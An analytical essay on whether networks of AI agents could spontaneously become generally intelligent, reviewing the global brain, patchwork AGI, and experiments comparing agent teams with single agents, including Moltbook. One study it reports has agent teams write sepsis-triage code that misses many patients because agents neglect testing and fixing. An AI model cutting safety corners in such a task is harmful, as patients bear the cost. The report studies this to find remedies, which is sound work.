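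Trained systems do not refute Landgrebe and Smith's claim about insects as they define it. Their definition comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted machines that could move around in changing surroundings and sense enough to maintain themselves and reproduce. A language model does not do this, and a driverless car needs people to repair it and build more. But Landgrebe and Smith based the claim on the same premise about training data that led them to the wrong conclusion about conversation, so the claim now has little support. Trained systems are not evidence against their separate claim about spontaneous evolution, because engineers built and trained all of these systems.

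## Whether a network of agents could be more general than its members

Companies already run AI agents on the internet that search, write software and analyse documents, so a network of agents would start with capable parts, whereas evolution on a network would have to build intelligence from almost nothing. The network of agents would still need a way to combine their skills into a general ability that none of them has alone.

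### The global brain

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, argued in 2012 that superhuman intelligence can emerge only in a self-organising network of people, computers and other technology, which he called the global brain. In his view, intelligence depends on constant exchange with the outside world through senses and actions. Billions of people with phones and sensors have plenty of this exchange, but a program that tried to improve itself inside a closed computer would lack it, like a brain in a vat.

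In the 1990s, Heylighen and Johan Bollen proposed a way for such a network to learn. Software would strengthen a link between two web pages whenever someone followed it. If many readers went from page A to page B and then to page C, the software would add a direct link from A to C. The web's structure would come to reflect what readers found useful, without anyone planning it.

This is a form of credit assignment, but it relies on the readers' judgement, because the software treats page C as worth reaching only because people chose to go there. Critics can likewise object that people supply the intelligence of the global brain as a whole. The objection doesn't refute Heylighen, who never said that the global brain would be purely artificial, but it means that a global brain would not by itself be an example of strong AI.

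Heylighen's claim that superhuman intelligence can emerge *only* in this way is also less convincing than it was in 2012, because laboratories have since trained models with very broad abilities inside data centres. He could reply that the models learned from text written by people who did interact with the world.

In a newer version of the idea, AI does more of the thinking. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, calls an AI system "hyperintelligent" if it outdoes people at everything, or if it far outdoes them at some things but has serious weaknesses at others, as language models do. She expects one or more such systems to spread across the internet and link up with the main apps and search engines. People who exchange information with them through phones, or one day brain implants, would become nodes in the network. She thinks hyperintelligent systems and human nodes already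 exist. It is harder to tell whether they already form a global brain, because such a brain could have hidden abilities, but in early 2025 she thought one was likely within five to ten years.

Schneider's main example is Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose search, email, maps and translation services increasingly work together. Alphabet is integrating them on purpose, so a global brain that grew out of them would hardly be spontaneous. Schneider also considers systems that might form as rival companies' services interact. These are better candidates for spontaneous emergence because no company would have planned the whole system.

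### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. It argues that AGI may first appear in a network made up mainly of AI agents, even if no member meets this definition on its own.

Their argument starts from the uneven skills of AI agents. A model may solve a PhD-level problem and then get an easy one wrong. Even agents built on the same model can have different strengths, because developers give them different tools and scaffolding (the software that guides a model through a task). Scaffolding designed for tax returns may make an agent better at tax and worse at everything else.

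Cost helps preserve this variety. Suppose sorting an invoice costs a dollar with a leading general model and five cents with a specialist that does it well enough. A company with a million invoices would save $950,000 by using the specialist. Tomašev and his co-authors expect some specialists to stay slightly cheaper even if general models become much cheaper.

The agents also need to find and hire one another. Two shared protocols help. The Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent lets agents exchange requests and results. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents.

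If all this is right, a network could acquire general ability gradually, as companies connect more agents to it. It could also do so suddenly, if someone introduced a better orchestrator, an agent that divides a job and assigns the pieces. Either way, people might not notice at first, since the usual tests examine one system at a time. The timing would depend on how much it costs companies to replace human work with connected agents, since the network will remain sparse if this stays expensive.

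### Who divides up the work?

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a financial report that no single agent in the network can produce. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the important figures from the filings, and agent D runs code to analyse them. Agent A then writes the report.

Suppose C finds that revenue rose from $200 million to $230 million while profit fell from $20 million to $16.1 million. D calculates that revenue grew by 15 per cent and that the profit margin shrank from 10 to 7 per cent. B finds a news story about a price cut. A can then write that the company seems to be buying growth with lower prices, a conclusion that depends on the work of all three.

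But A's contribution is the hardest to replace. It has to work out what a financial report needs, choose suitable agents and notice if C has mistaken thousands for millions. A general network would need something that could do this for almost any task. A single orchestrator that could do so would already be close to general, and the other agents would be more like its tools.

Tomašev and colleagues think a network might also work without a central orchestrator, if agents bought skills directly from one another. The agents would then share the planning too, since each would only need to know what to ask for next. Similarly, a car maker buys microchips without knowing how to make them.

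Payment would also give such a network a partial solution to the credit assignment problem. A customer who loses money because of a bad report may stop hiring A, which gives A a reason to replace C, although A may blame the wrong agent. No customer pays the network to become more general, but developers can earn money by offering skills it lacks, so its range of skills could grow without anyone intending it.

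The engineer K. Eric Drexler had described a similar system several years earlier, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He imagines all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each AI service covers a region of this space, like a tile on a floor, and software sends each task to a service that covers it. For example, a request to label the objects in a photograph of Mars might land near a service trained on desert scenes, which developers could use as it is or adapt. If a task falls into a gap between tiles, it goes to a service that develops new services.

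Drexler argues that a large enough set of AI services would itself be a general intelligence, even if each service covered only a small range of tasks. He compares it to a company where chemists, accountants and engineers each know their own field and would gain little from merging their daily work.

Drexler's gap-filling services would let a network gain new skills, which a general intelligence must be able to do. Agents A to D in the financial example only combine the skills they already have. However, Drexler expected people to guide the development of new services, so his system would be less spontaneous than an unplanned patchwork.

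### Signs that it has happened

Tomašev and colleagues would look mainly for a group of agents that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough areas to count as general intelligence. Observers would therefore have to test the members as well as the group, since ten agents might pass a law exam only because one of them knows law.

Observers could also track the most complex tasks that groups of agents complete, and how often new combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability. Another sign would be a change in the pattern of contacts between agents, such as stable sub-networks that exchange a lot of data and might act as "intelligence cores".

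These cores would bring back a lasting architecture, which the internet lacks according to the argument against spontaneous emergence. Each core would need to keep a fixed organisation, made up of its division of roles and its records of which agents are reliable. Its machines and the connections between its agents could change. An agent's software can move from one server to another, and the core would continue if A replaced C with another agent that reads documents equally well.

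A patchwork AGI might not need cores, since Tomašev and colleagues present them as something to look for, not as a requirement. If it did need them, premise 2 would be right about organisation, but premise 3 would be wrong about the internet, because the agents would have built a stable organisation on top of its changing hardware. Slow connections would hardly matter, because agents can work for minutes between messages.

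### Whether single models will get there first

Patchwork AGI requires a period when the network has general ability but no single model does. To show how limited single models were, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time.

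This figure is now out of date for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the record at about five hours in January 2026 and says a model released soon afterwards reached about 12. METR, the evaluation organisation that produces these estimates, updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding tasks that take people far longer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon would reach 160 hours, a working month, in about 15 months.

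The exact time horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under different assumptions. But if the human completion times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a 12-hour horizon, that gives a range of about 5 to 28 hours, all of it above the old three-hour limit.

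But a long time horizon on software tasks doesn't make a model general. Newsroom America describes how METR also gave models tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Work inside companies may be harder for models than METR's tasks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates of task length were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

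Single models therefore still have uneven skills, as the patchwork hypothesis assumes. But a network can fill these gaps only if its members have different ones. Suppose three agents can each solve six out of ten kinds of problem. If they fail at different kinds, the network may be able to solve all ten, but if they all fail at the same four, adding more agents like them won't help.

Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. But copies also share the same weaknesses. A search tool can give a copy facts it lacked, but is less likely to give it better judgement about which research question to pursue. If no available AI has that judgement, the network will have to get it from people.

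Tomašev and colleagues accept that including people makes the idea almost trivial. They would still count a network as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the agents set the goals and coordinated the work while people did only narrow or physical jobs, which would not include deciding which research is worth doing.

Patchwork AGI has probably become less likely since 2025. Single models are quickly getting better at tasks with checkable answers, and the skills they still lack are often missing in other agents too. Companies may still build large networks of cheap specialists, but by the time a network has general ability, one of its members may have it as well.

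### The case for systems of agents

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that no single model will excel at everything and that systems of agents are a foreseeable path to AGI. They call this limitation of single models the "average trap". A simple example is a model with one adjustable number, θ, whose error is (θ − 1)² on one task and (θ + 1)² on another. If both tasks matter equally, the best compromise is θ = 0, which gives an error of 1 on each. Two specialists, one with θ = 1 and the other with θ = −1, would each have zero error on their own task.

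But a large model can respond differently to different tasks. Suppose we add a second number, φ, and let the model use θ + φ on the first task and θ − φ on the second. With θ = 0 and φ = 1, it makes no errors on either task. Real models have billions of parameters and their output depends on the request, so they can often avoid compromising between tasks.

Liao and colleagues also argue that specialists need less data. They calculate that when a model learns a problem with D independent dimensions from N examples, its error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/D), so halving the error takes 2ᴰ times as many examples. That is about a million times as many for a problem with 20 dimensions, but only 32 times as many for a specialist whose part of the problem has five.

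This comparison assumes that the single model can't discover how the problem divides into parts, but some models can. Drexler describes a translation system with thousands of small component networks, which came to specialise in different aspects of language during training without anyone assigning them. Liao and colleagues agree that such models use the same principle, but point out that separate agents can also use tools and work through several steps.

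Adding agents also adds ways to fail. In the same analysis, when a neural network chooses which agent gets each task, the limit on its error rate grows with the square root of the number of agents. A hundred times as many agents would raise that limit tenfold unless the network had more examples to learn from. Mistakes accumulate when agents work in a chain. If each agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time and every step has to work, a chain of four succeeds 81 per cent of the time and a chain of 20 only 36 per cent.

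Liao and colleagues recommend that agents check or vote on results before important decisions, much as von Neumann used majority votes to correct errors in signals carried by bundles of wires. They acknowledge that adding agents often makes a system less reliable, which they attribute largely to how developers connect them. Because they recommend careful design, their paper better supports building a general system of agents than expecting one to emerge by itself. A market might find good arrangements by trial and error, but their calculations don't show that it would.

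### An archipelago of experts

Even if a network of specialists could perform every task, some researchers would not call it intelligent. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, which means solving many different problems with a few compact ideas. One of their examples is the inverse-square law. Gravity, electric forces and sound all follow it, falling to a quarter of their strength when the distance doubles. They contrast this kind of understanding with "vast assemblages of diverse calculators", which fairly describes a network of specialists.

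In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies that most human expertise would fail this standard too. In a 1980 study by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, participants read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. They were then asked how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one experiment that gave no hint of a connection, only 3 of 15 participants found the solution.

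Experts often do badly just outside their own field. Kilov cites studies in which neurologists struggled to diagnose heart patients, and radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. He concludes that human experts rely mainly on a large stock of specialised patterns. If that counts as intelligence, so should an "archipelago" of millions of AI modules, each excellent at one thing and only loosely connected to the rest.

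In one version of the tumour study, all the participants solved the problem when the experimenters told them to use the story. Isolated modules couldn't apply the story in this way. Human experts can also retrain, so a neurologist could become a cardiologist. An archipelago would match these abilities only if something carried ideas between the islands and created new islands, as Drexler's gap-filling services would.

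With those additions, Kilov's conclusion seems right for strong AI in the sense of general ability, since a large collection of specialized methods could pass tests of ability. But such a collection might not be emergent by Krakauer's definition, which requires a new and shorter description of the whole. Its shortest accurate description might be a list of the methods.

### Designed parts and an undesigned whole

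Engineers design a patchwork's agents, the protocols that connect them and the data centres they run in. The patchwork could still arise spontaneously if companies connected their agents for separate purposes, such as sorting invoices or booking freight, and nobody intended the network to become general. It would rely on fault tolerance and synchronisation that people had designed for other reasons, which is one of the ways around premise 4.

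General ability would not be spontaneous if a company assembled agents to handle any task a customer might request. An orchestrator for the open network is harder to classify. If its developers only wanted to find cheaper agents for jobs the network could already do, any general ability that resulted would be unexpected. But if they wanted the network to handle every task, they would have designed it to be general, even if they had built none of the other agents.

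A general assistant is worth a great deal of money, and researchers such as Liao and colleagues recommend building one out of many agents. A spontaneous patchwork AGI would have to appear before any deliberate effort succeeded.

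## What experiments with groups of AI agents show

A network of agents counts as patchwork AGI only if it can do things that none of its agents can do alone. Researchers have tested whether groups of language-model agents can do this, both in small teams and on a social network with more than two million agents.

A group of agents can beat a single agent for reasons that have little to do with working together. The group may get more attempts. If an agent solves a problem 30 per cent of the time, at least one of ten independent copies will solve it about 97 per cent of the time, but so will one agent that tries ten times. The group may also use more computing, or contain one strong member that solves the problems alone. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) rules out this last explanation by requiring a group to beat its best member. Ruling out the other two requires giving the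 single agent as much computing as the whole group.

### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents worked in parallel without contact, and a program joined their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debated with one another. A hybrid team had an orchestrator and some direct messages between workers. Kim and colleagues designed all four structures. They gave teams and single agents the same tools and instructions and a similar total number of steps.

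The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Finding information on web pages | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Operating a computer by text commands | 34 | 35 | 28 |

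Teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average across all tasks and structures, but results ranged from 81 per cent better to 70 per cent worse.

Financial analysis suits a team because different agents can read the news, company filings and operating figures at the same time. Teams of independent agents scored about 20 percentage points higher than a single agent, and centralised teams scored 28 points higher. Even on this task, therefore, most of the improvement came from working in parallel, and contact between agents added the rest.

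A single agent makes a diorite wall in Minecraft in three steps: it looks up the recipe, moves the diorite and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the other two used up steps and messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could complete more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. The threshold is rough, since their statistical model explained only about two-fifths of the variation in new cases. If it holds, teams of agents will be useful for fewer tasks as models improve, unless people also give them harder tasks.

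Kim and colleagues used the agents' logs to estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. They reported it as a multiplication of errors, 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralised teams. Teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did. Once the researchers took other features of the teams into account, the multiplication of errors no longer helped to predict performance.

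*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) controlled the amount of computing more directly, by limiting the number of tokens a system could use for thinking. It compared one agent with five team designs on questions whose answers depend on a chain of several facts. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 42 per cent correctly on average, and the best team design, in which agents debated, answered 39 per cent. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 43 per cent and three of the team designs scored 42. Teams were ahead only at 100 tokens, which was too few for the single agent or the teams to reason usefully.

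Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem called the data processing inequality. A message depends only on what its sender knows, so it cannot contain more information about the answer than the sender had. For example, if one agent summarizes a contract for another, the summary may leave out an important clause, but it cannot reveal one that wasn't in the contract.

The theorem is about information, though, and leaves out the work of extracting it. A large number determines its prime factors, but an agent that receives the factors in a message may save years of calculation. The theorem also compares the team with a single agent that has all the team's information. On the internet, a hospital's records and a bank's accounts have different owners, and there may be no agent that can see both.

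Teams can also do better than a single agent when that agent has trouble using the information it has. Tran and Kiela replaced random parts of the text with meaningless tokens. At 30 per cent replacement, the single agent did better than a team that worked through the question in stages, but at 70 per cent the team did clearly better.

### When each person has a separate agent

On an open network, agents usually work for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested how much this matters in 77 scenarios where several users had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In each scenario, they compared a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone, with a group of agents that each served one user.

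In one set of scenarios, between four and sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the value of the best possible plan. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message one another and 7 per cent when they couldn't. Many agents in the larger groups did nothing. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of agents took some action in groups of four, but only 10 per cent did in groups of sixteen.

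The coordinator had an advantage because it saw every user's request from the start. But agents on the internet also lack that advantage, since each starts with only its own user's request and has to learn about the others.

In another set of scenarios, messages often arrived too late. Agents filled a shared food order or holiday booking, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Someone almost always sent this request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases, the agent placed the order before the message had entered the text it was working from. Groups honoured the request much less often in those cases.

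Placing an order is a commitment in Hellerstein's sense because it rules out the alternatives. Paliskara and colleagues tested a simple form of coordination at that point by rerunning failed attempts with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. Groups of Opus 5 agents then honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers reran the attempts unchanged.

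Separate agents can do better than a coordinator when they are given extra instructions. At the clinic, agents had to find appointments for urgent patients in a full calendar and rebook the patients they displaced. Opus 5 groups did this for 70.5 per cent of urgent patients, and the coordinator did it for 84.3 per cent. The groups reached 95.3 per cent after Paliskara and colleagues told their agents to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call. The coordinator didn't have these instructions, so the result is better evidence that the instructions help than that having many agents does.

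### Nobody's job

Teams can neglect something important even if all their members work for the same person. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs, a single agent wrote the whole program. In others, a manager split it into eight parts and gave each to a different coder.

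The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating only those 27 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

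With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, programs written by teams of agents caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. These figures don't show that teams were worse at programming, because they measure how the agents balanced catching cases against cost, and a program that misses more patients also costs less.

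Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have long studied in human bystanders. They had another AI model read the agents' logs and found that agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and, if they noticed that it missed patients, less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. But in a second experiment, where agents built a news recommender and had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones, these three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

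The researchers then tried several remedies. The figures below are averages over the five models on the sepsis task.

| Arrangement | Extra share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points |
| Written safety specification | 15 points |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 points |

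The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems.

This is a small example of the credit assignment problem. Each coder could finish a part that worked as specified, but only an agent that tested the parts together could discover that one of them needed to change. A network that grew without a plan would have no such agent unless somebody had a reason to provide one.

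### Riedl's test for synergy

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for coordination that nobody had assigned. Ten agents each guessed a number, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, did not know the group's size, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

Agents that all behave in the same way may never succeed. Suppose the guesses of ten agents must add up to 503. If they all guess 50, the total is 500, which is too low, and if they all move to 51, it is 510, which is too high. They need to guess differently, for example with three guessing 51 and seven guessing 50.

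Riedl measured synergy, which is information that several parts provide together but not separately. For example, one coin alone says nothing about whether two tossed coins match, but seeing both settles the question. His main test uses mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If V is the gap between the group's total and the target, the score is

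(information in V now about V next round) − (sum of the information in each agent's guess about V next round).

If V provides 0.5 bits about the next round and each of the ten guesses provides 0.02, the score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A positive score indicates synergy. If each guess provides 0.08 bits, the score is −0.3, but this doesn't rule out synergy, because the guesses may contain the same information, which the formula would count ten times.

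Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents and compared their scores with scores from shuffled data to account for chance patterns. A third of the groups had plain instructions. In another third, each agent also had an invented personality, and in the rest, the agents had personalities and were told to think about what the others might do. All three conditions showed synergy overall, but the effect was weak. Only about 3.5 per cent of groups were individually significant at the usual threshold, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance, so the evidence comes from combining many groups.

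Agents that thought about the others were the most likely to settle into different, stable roles, and only in their condition did the group's behaviour become stable. Even so, the three conditions had similar success rates. Groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy (overlapping information), which Riedl interprets as complementary roles combined with a shared aim.

Riedl did not compare the groups with a single agent, as he points out. A single agent that chose the whole total could find any number from 1 to 1,000 in ten guesses by halving the range each time. The task is hard only because it is split among ten agents that can't communicate. He also notes that very simple systems can have synergy, so finding it doesn't mean a group is intelligent.

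In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose synergy as a minimum requirement for calling a system's behaviour emergent. They argue that synergy requires parts that differ, because identical parts can only repeat one another. They also describe a trade-off between synergy and fault tolerance. Redundant information survives the loss of a part, but synergy may disappear if a single part fails. An ability that depends on several different agents at once would be fragile on a network where agents come and go, unless every role had spare agents.

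*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows that agents can coordinate badly when they are too alike. Nine agents had to spread their requests over services with limited capacity, and they left some of that capacity unused. The researchers gave the agents numbers to use in choosing. With two of the models, groups did markedly better when each agent had a different number than when all nine had the same one, although the agents chose each service about equally often overall. For example, if agents pick service A when their number is below 60, nine agents with the same number all choose the same service, while nine with different numbers spread out.

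### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post. It opened on 28 January 2026, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity." *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta acquired the site in March.

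People were responsible for much of this. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have, and that a flaw let anyone post as any agent. Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents acted by themselves. Most agents run on software that wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone posts at a steady rhythm. A person who tells it to post breaks that rhythm. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

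Li traced six themes that had attracted wide attention, and none clearly began with an autonomous agent. Four started with accounts that posted irregularly or faded after a site shutdown, one followed the site's own suggestions, and one had mixed origins. Timing is imperfect evidence of autonomy because a person can also write instructions for an agent that posts on schedule, so the share of independent agents could be even smaller.

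Studies of the agents' social behaviour reached different but compatible conclusions. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed more than 4 million posts by about 185,000 active agents and found many of the statistical patterns seen in human online communities. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found "interaction without influence", in which agents took little notice of feedback and the community developed no lasting leaders or shared memory. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the activity is either a thin imitation of human conversation or a social form unlike ours. Language models learn from human text, so their posts could show human-like statistical patterns even if the agents learned nothing from one another.

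For *Superminds Test*, Li and colleagues posted 2,158 very difficult exam questions on Moltbook from accounts disguised as ordinary agents. The discussions reached the right answer to three of them (0.14 per cent). Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0 per cent correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7 per cent. Moltbook's score was low mainly because 98.4 per cent of the questions received no comments. On the 35 that did, the discussions were right 8.6 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 20.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

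Agents also ignored most of the easier tasks. The researchers posted 103 school arithmetic problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Agents ignored 93 of the problems, but they made 12 attempts at the other 10, and 11 of those were correct. In a third test, agents only had to continue a count, but 35 of the 50 posts got no reply.

The comparison puts Moltbook at a disadvantage, because the researchers asked the single models to answer and nobody asked the agents to. It is therefore little evidence of what two million agents could do if they tried. It is still a fair test of spontaneous collective ability, because spontaneous cooperation has to happen without anyone asking for it.

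### Holos

Other researchers are designing systems for millions of agents. *Holos* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that generates agents automatically by combining a role, a quality and a task, such as a privacy-focused senior analyst who visualises financial reports. The agents are stored as short descriptions and use almost no computing power until an orchestrator calls on them. The system gives similar agents different tools so that they don't all become alike, and an internal market rewards agents that do good work.

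Nie and colleagues believe that general intelligence is more likely to come from such a system than from one large model. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning algorithm does better than any other on average across all possible tasks. But a group of agents with a rule for combining their answers is also an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it too. The theorem also gives equal weight to every possible task, including predicting pure noise, whereas the tasks people care about have patterns that a single model can learn.

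If Holos did become generally intelligent, the result would not be spontaneous, because its developers are aiming for exactly that.

### A fair test

Large teams of agents can do impressive work. Paliskara and colleagues mention that OpenAI used many agents working together to obtain its 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. To find out whether such a team has an ability its members lack, we would need to know how well one of its agents would have done with the same total computing.

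1. Choose new tasks with checkable answers from many areas, before seeing what the network is good at.
2. Give each member the same tasks, with the network's tools, information and total computing budget. Let it spend the budget on longer thinking or repeated attempts.
3. Let the members work without contact, and pick the final answer by the same method the network uses.
4. Run the network normally, without human help.
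5. Replace each member in turn with a weaker one, to find out whether a single agent is responsible for the result.

Suppose the network solves 620 of 1,000 tasks, its best member solves 600, and the members without contact solve 615. Contact has then added five tasks, which could easily be luck. If the best member had solved 400 and the members without contact 450, contact would have added 170.

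It also matters which tasks the network solves. If one agent knows law and another knows medicine, a network that sends each question to the right agent will do better overall than either, even though it answers only questions that one of them could already answer. This is useful and may be enough for a broad range of skills, but it is a weaker achievement than combining the agents' knowledge to solve a problem that neither could solve alone. The patchwork AGI hypothesis is about the stronger achievement, so the test should count those problems separately.

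The step where members work without contact with each other is easy to overlook. Kim and colleagues' independent teams come close to it. Without those teams, the whole 28-point gain in financial analysis would have seemed to come from coordination.

### Loose coupling, roles and shared records

Independent teams, whose agents had no contact with one another, did worse than centralised ones on five of Kim and colleagues' six sets of tasks. But letting agents message one another did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message one another succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for those that could. All the agents could read and write shared patient notes and a shared calendar, so they coordinated through a lasting record, somewhat as ants do through trails. A shared food order was less useful for coordination because it listed the items without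 the reasons for them.

Assigned roles helped most when the task required one agent to oversee all of the work. The safety lead did this for the sepsis program, and an extra agent directed the researchers who shared a computing budget. A shared rule can sometimes replace a leader. In scenarios where agents competed to get software changes approved before a deadline, Opus 5 agents that knew the official order of priority did about as well without a leader as with one.

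Roles, rules and records are part of how a group is organised and don't require lasting links between particular agents, though researchers would have to replace agents mid-task to test this directly.

In nearly all these cases, the researchers organised the agents. Riedl's groups are a partial exception, because his agents developed complementary roles that nobody had assigned, although they did so most clearly after he had told them to think about one another. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* that open networks will also need designed organisation, through a layer of software that announces tasks, verifies agents' identities, tracks their reputations and sets the terms of cooperation. Their evidence so far consists of simulations and prototypes.
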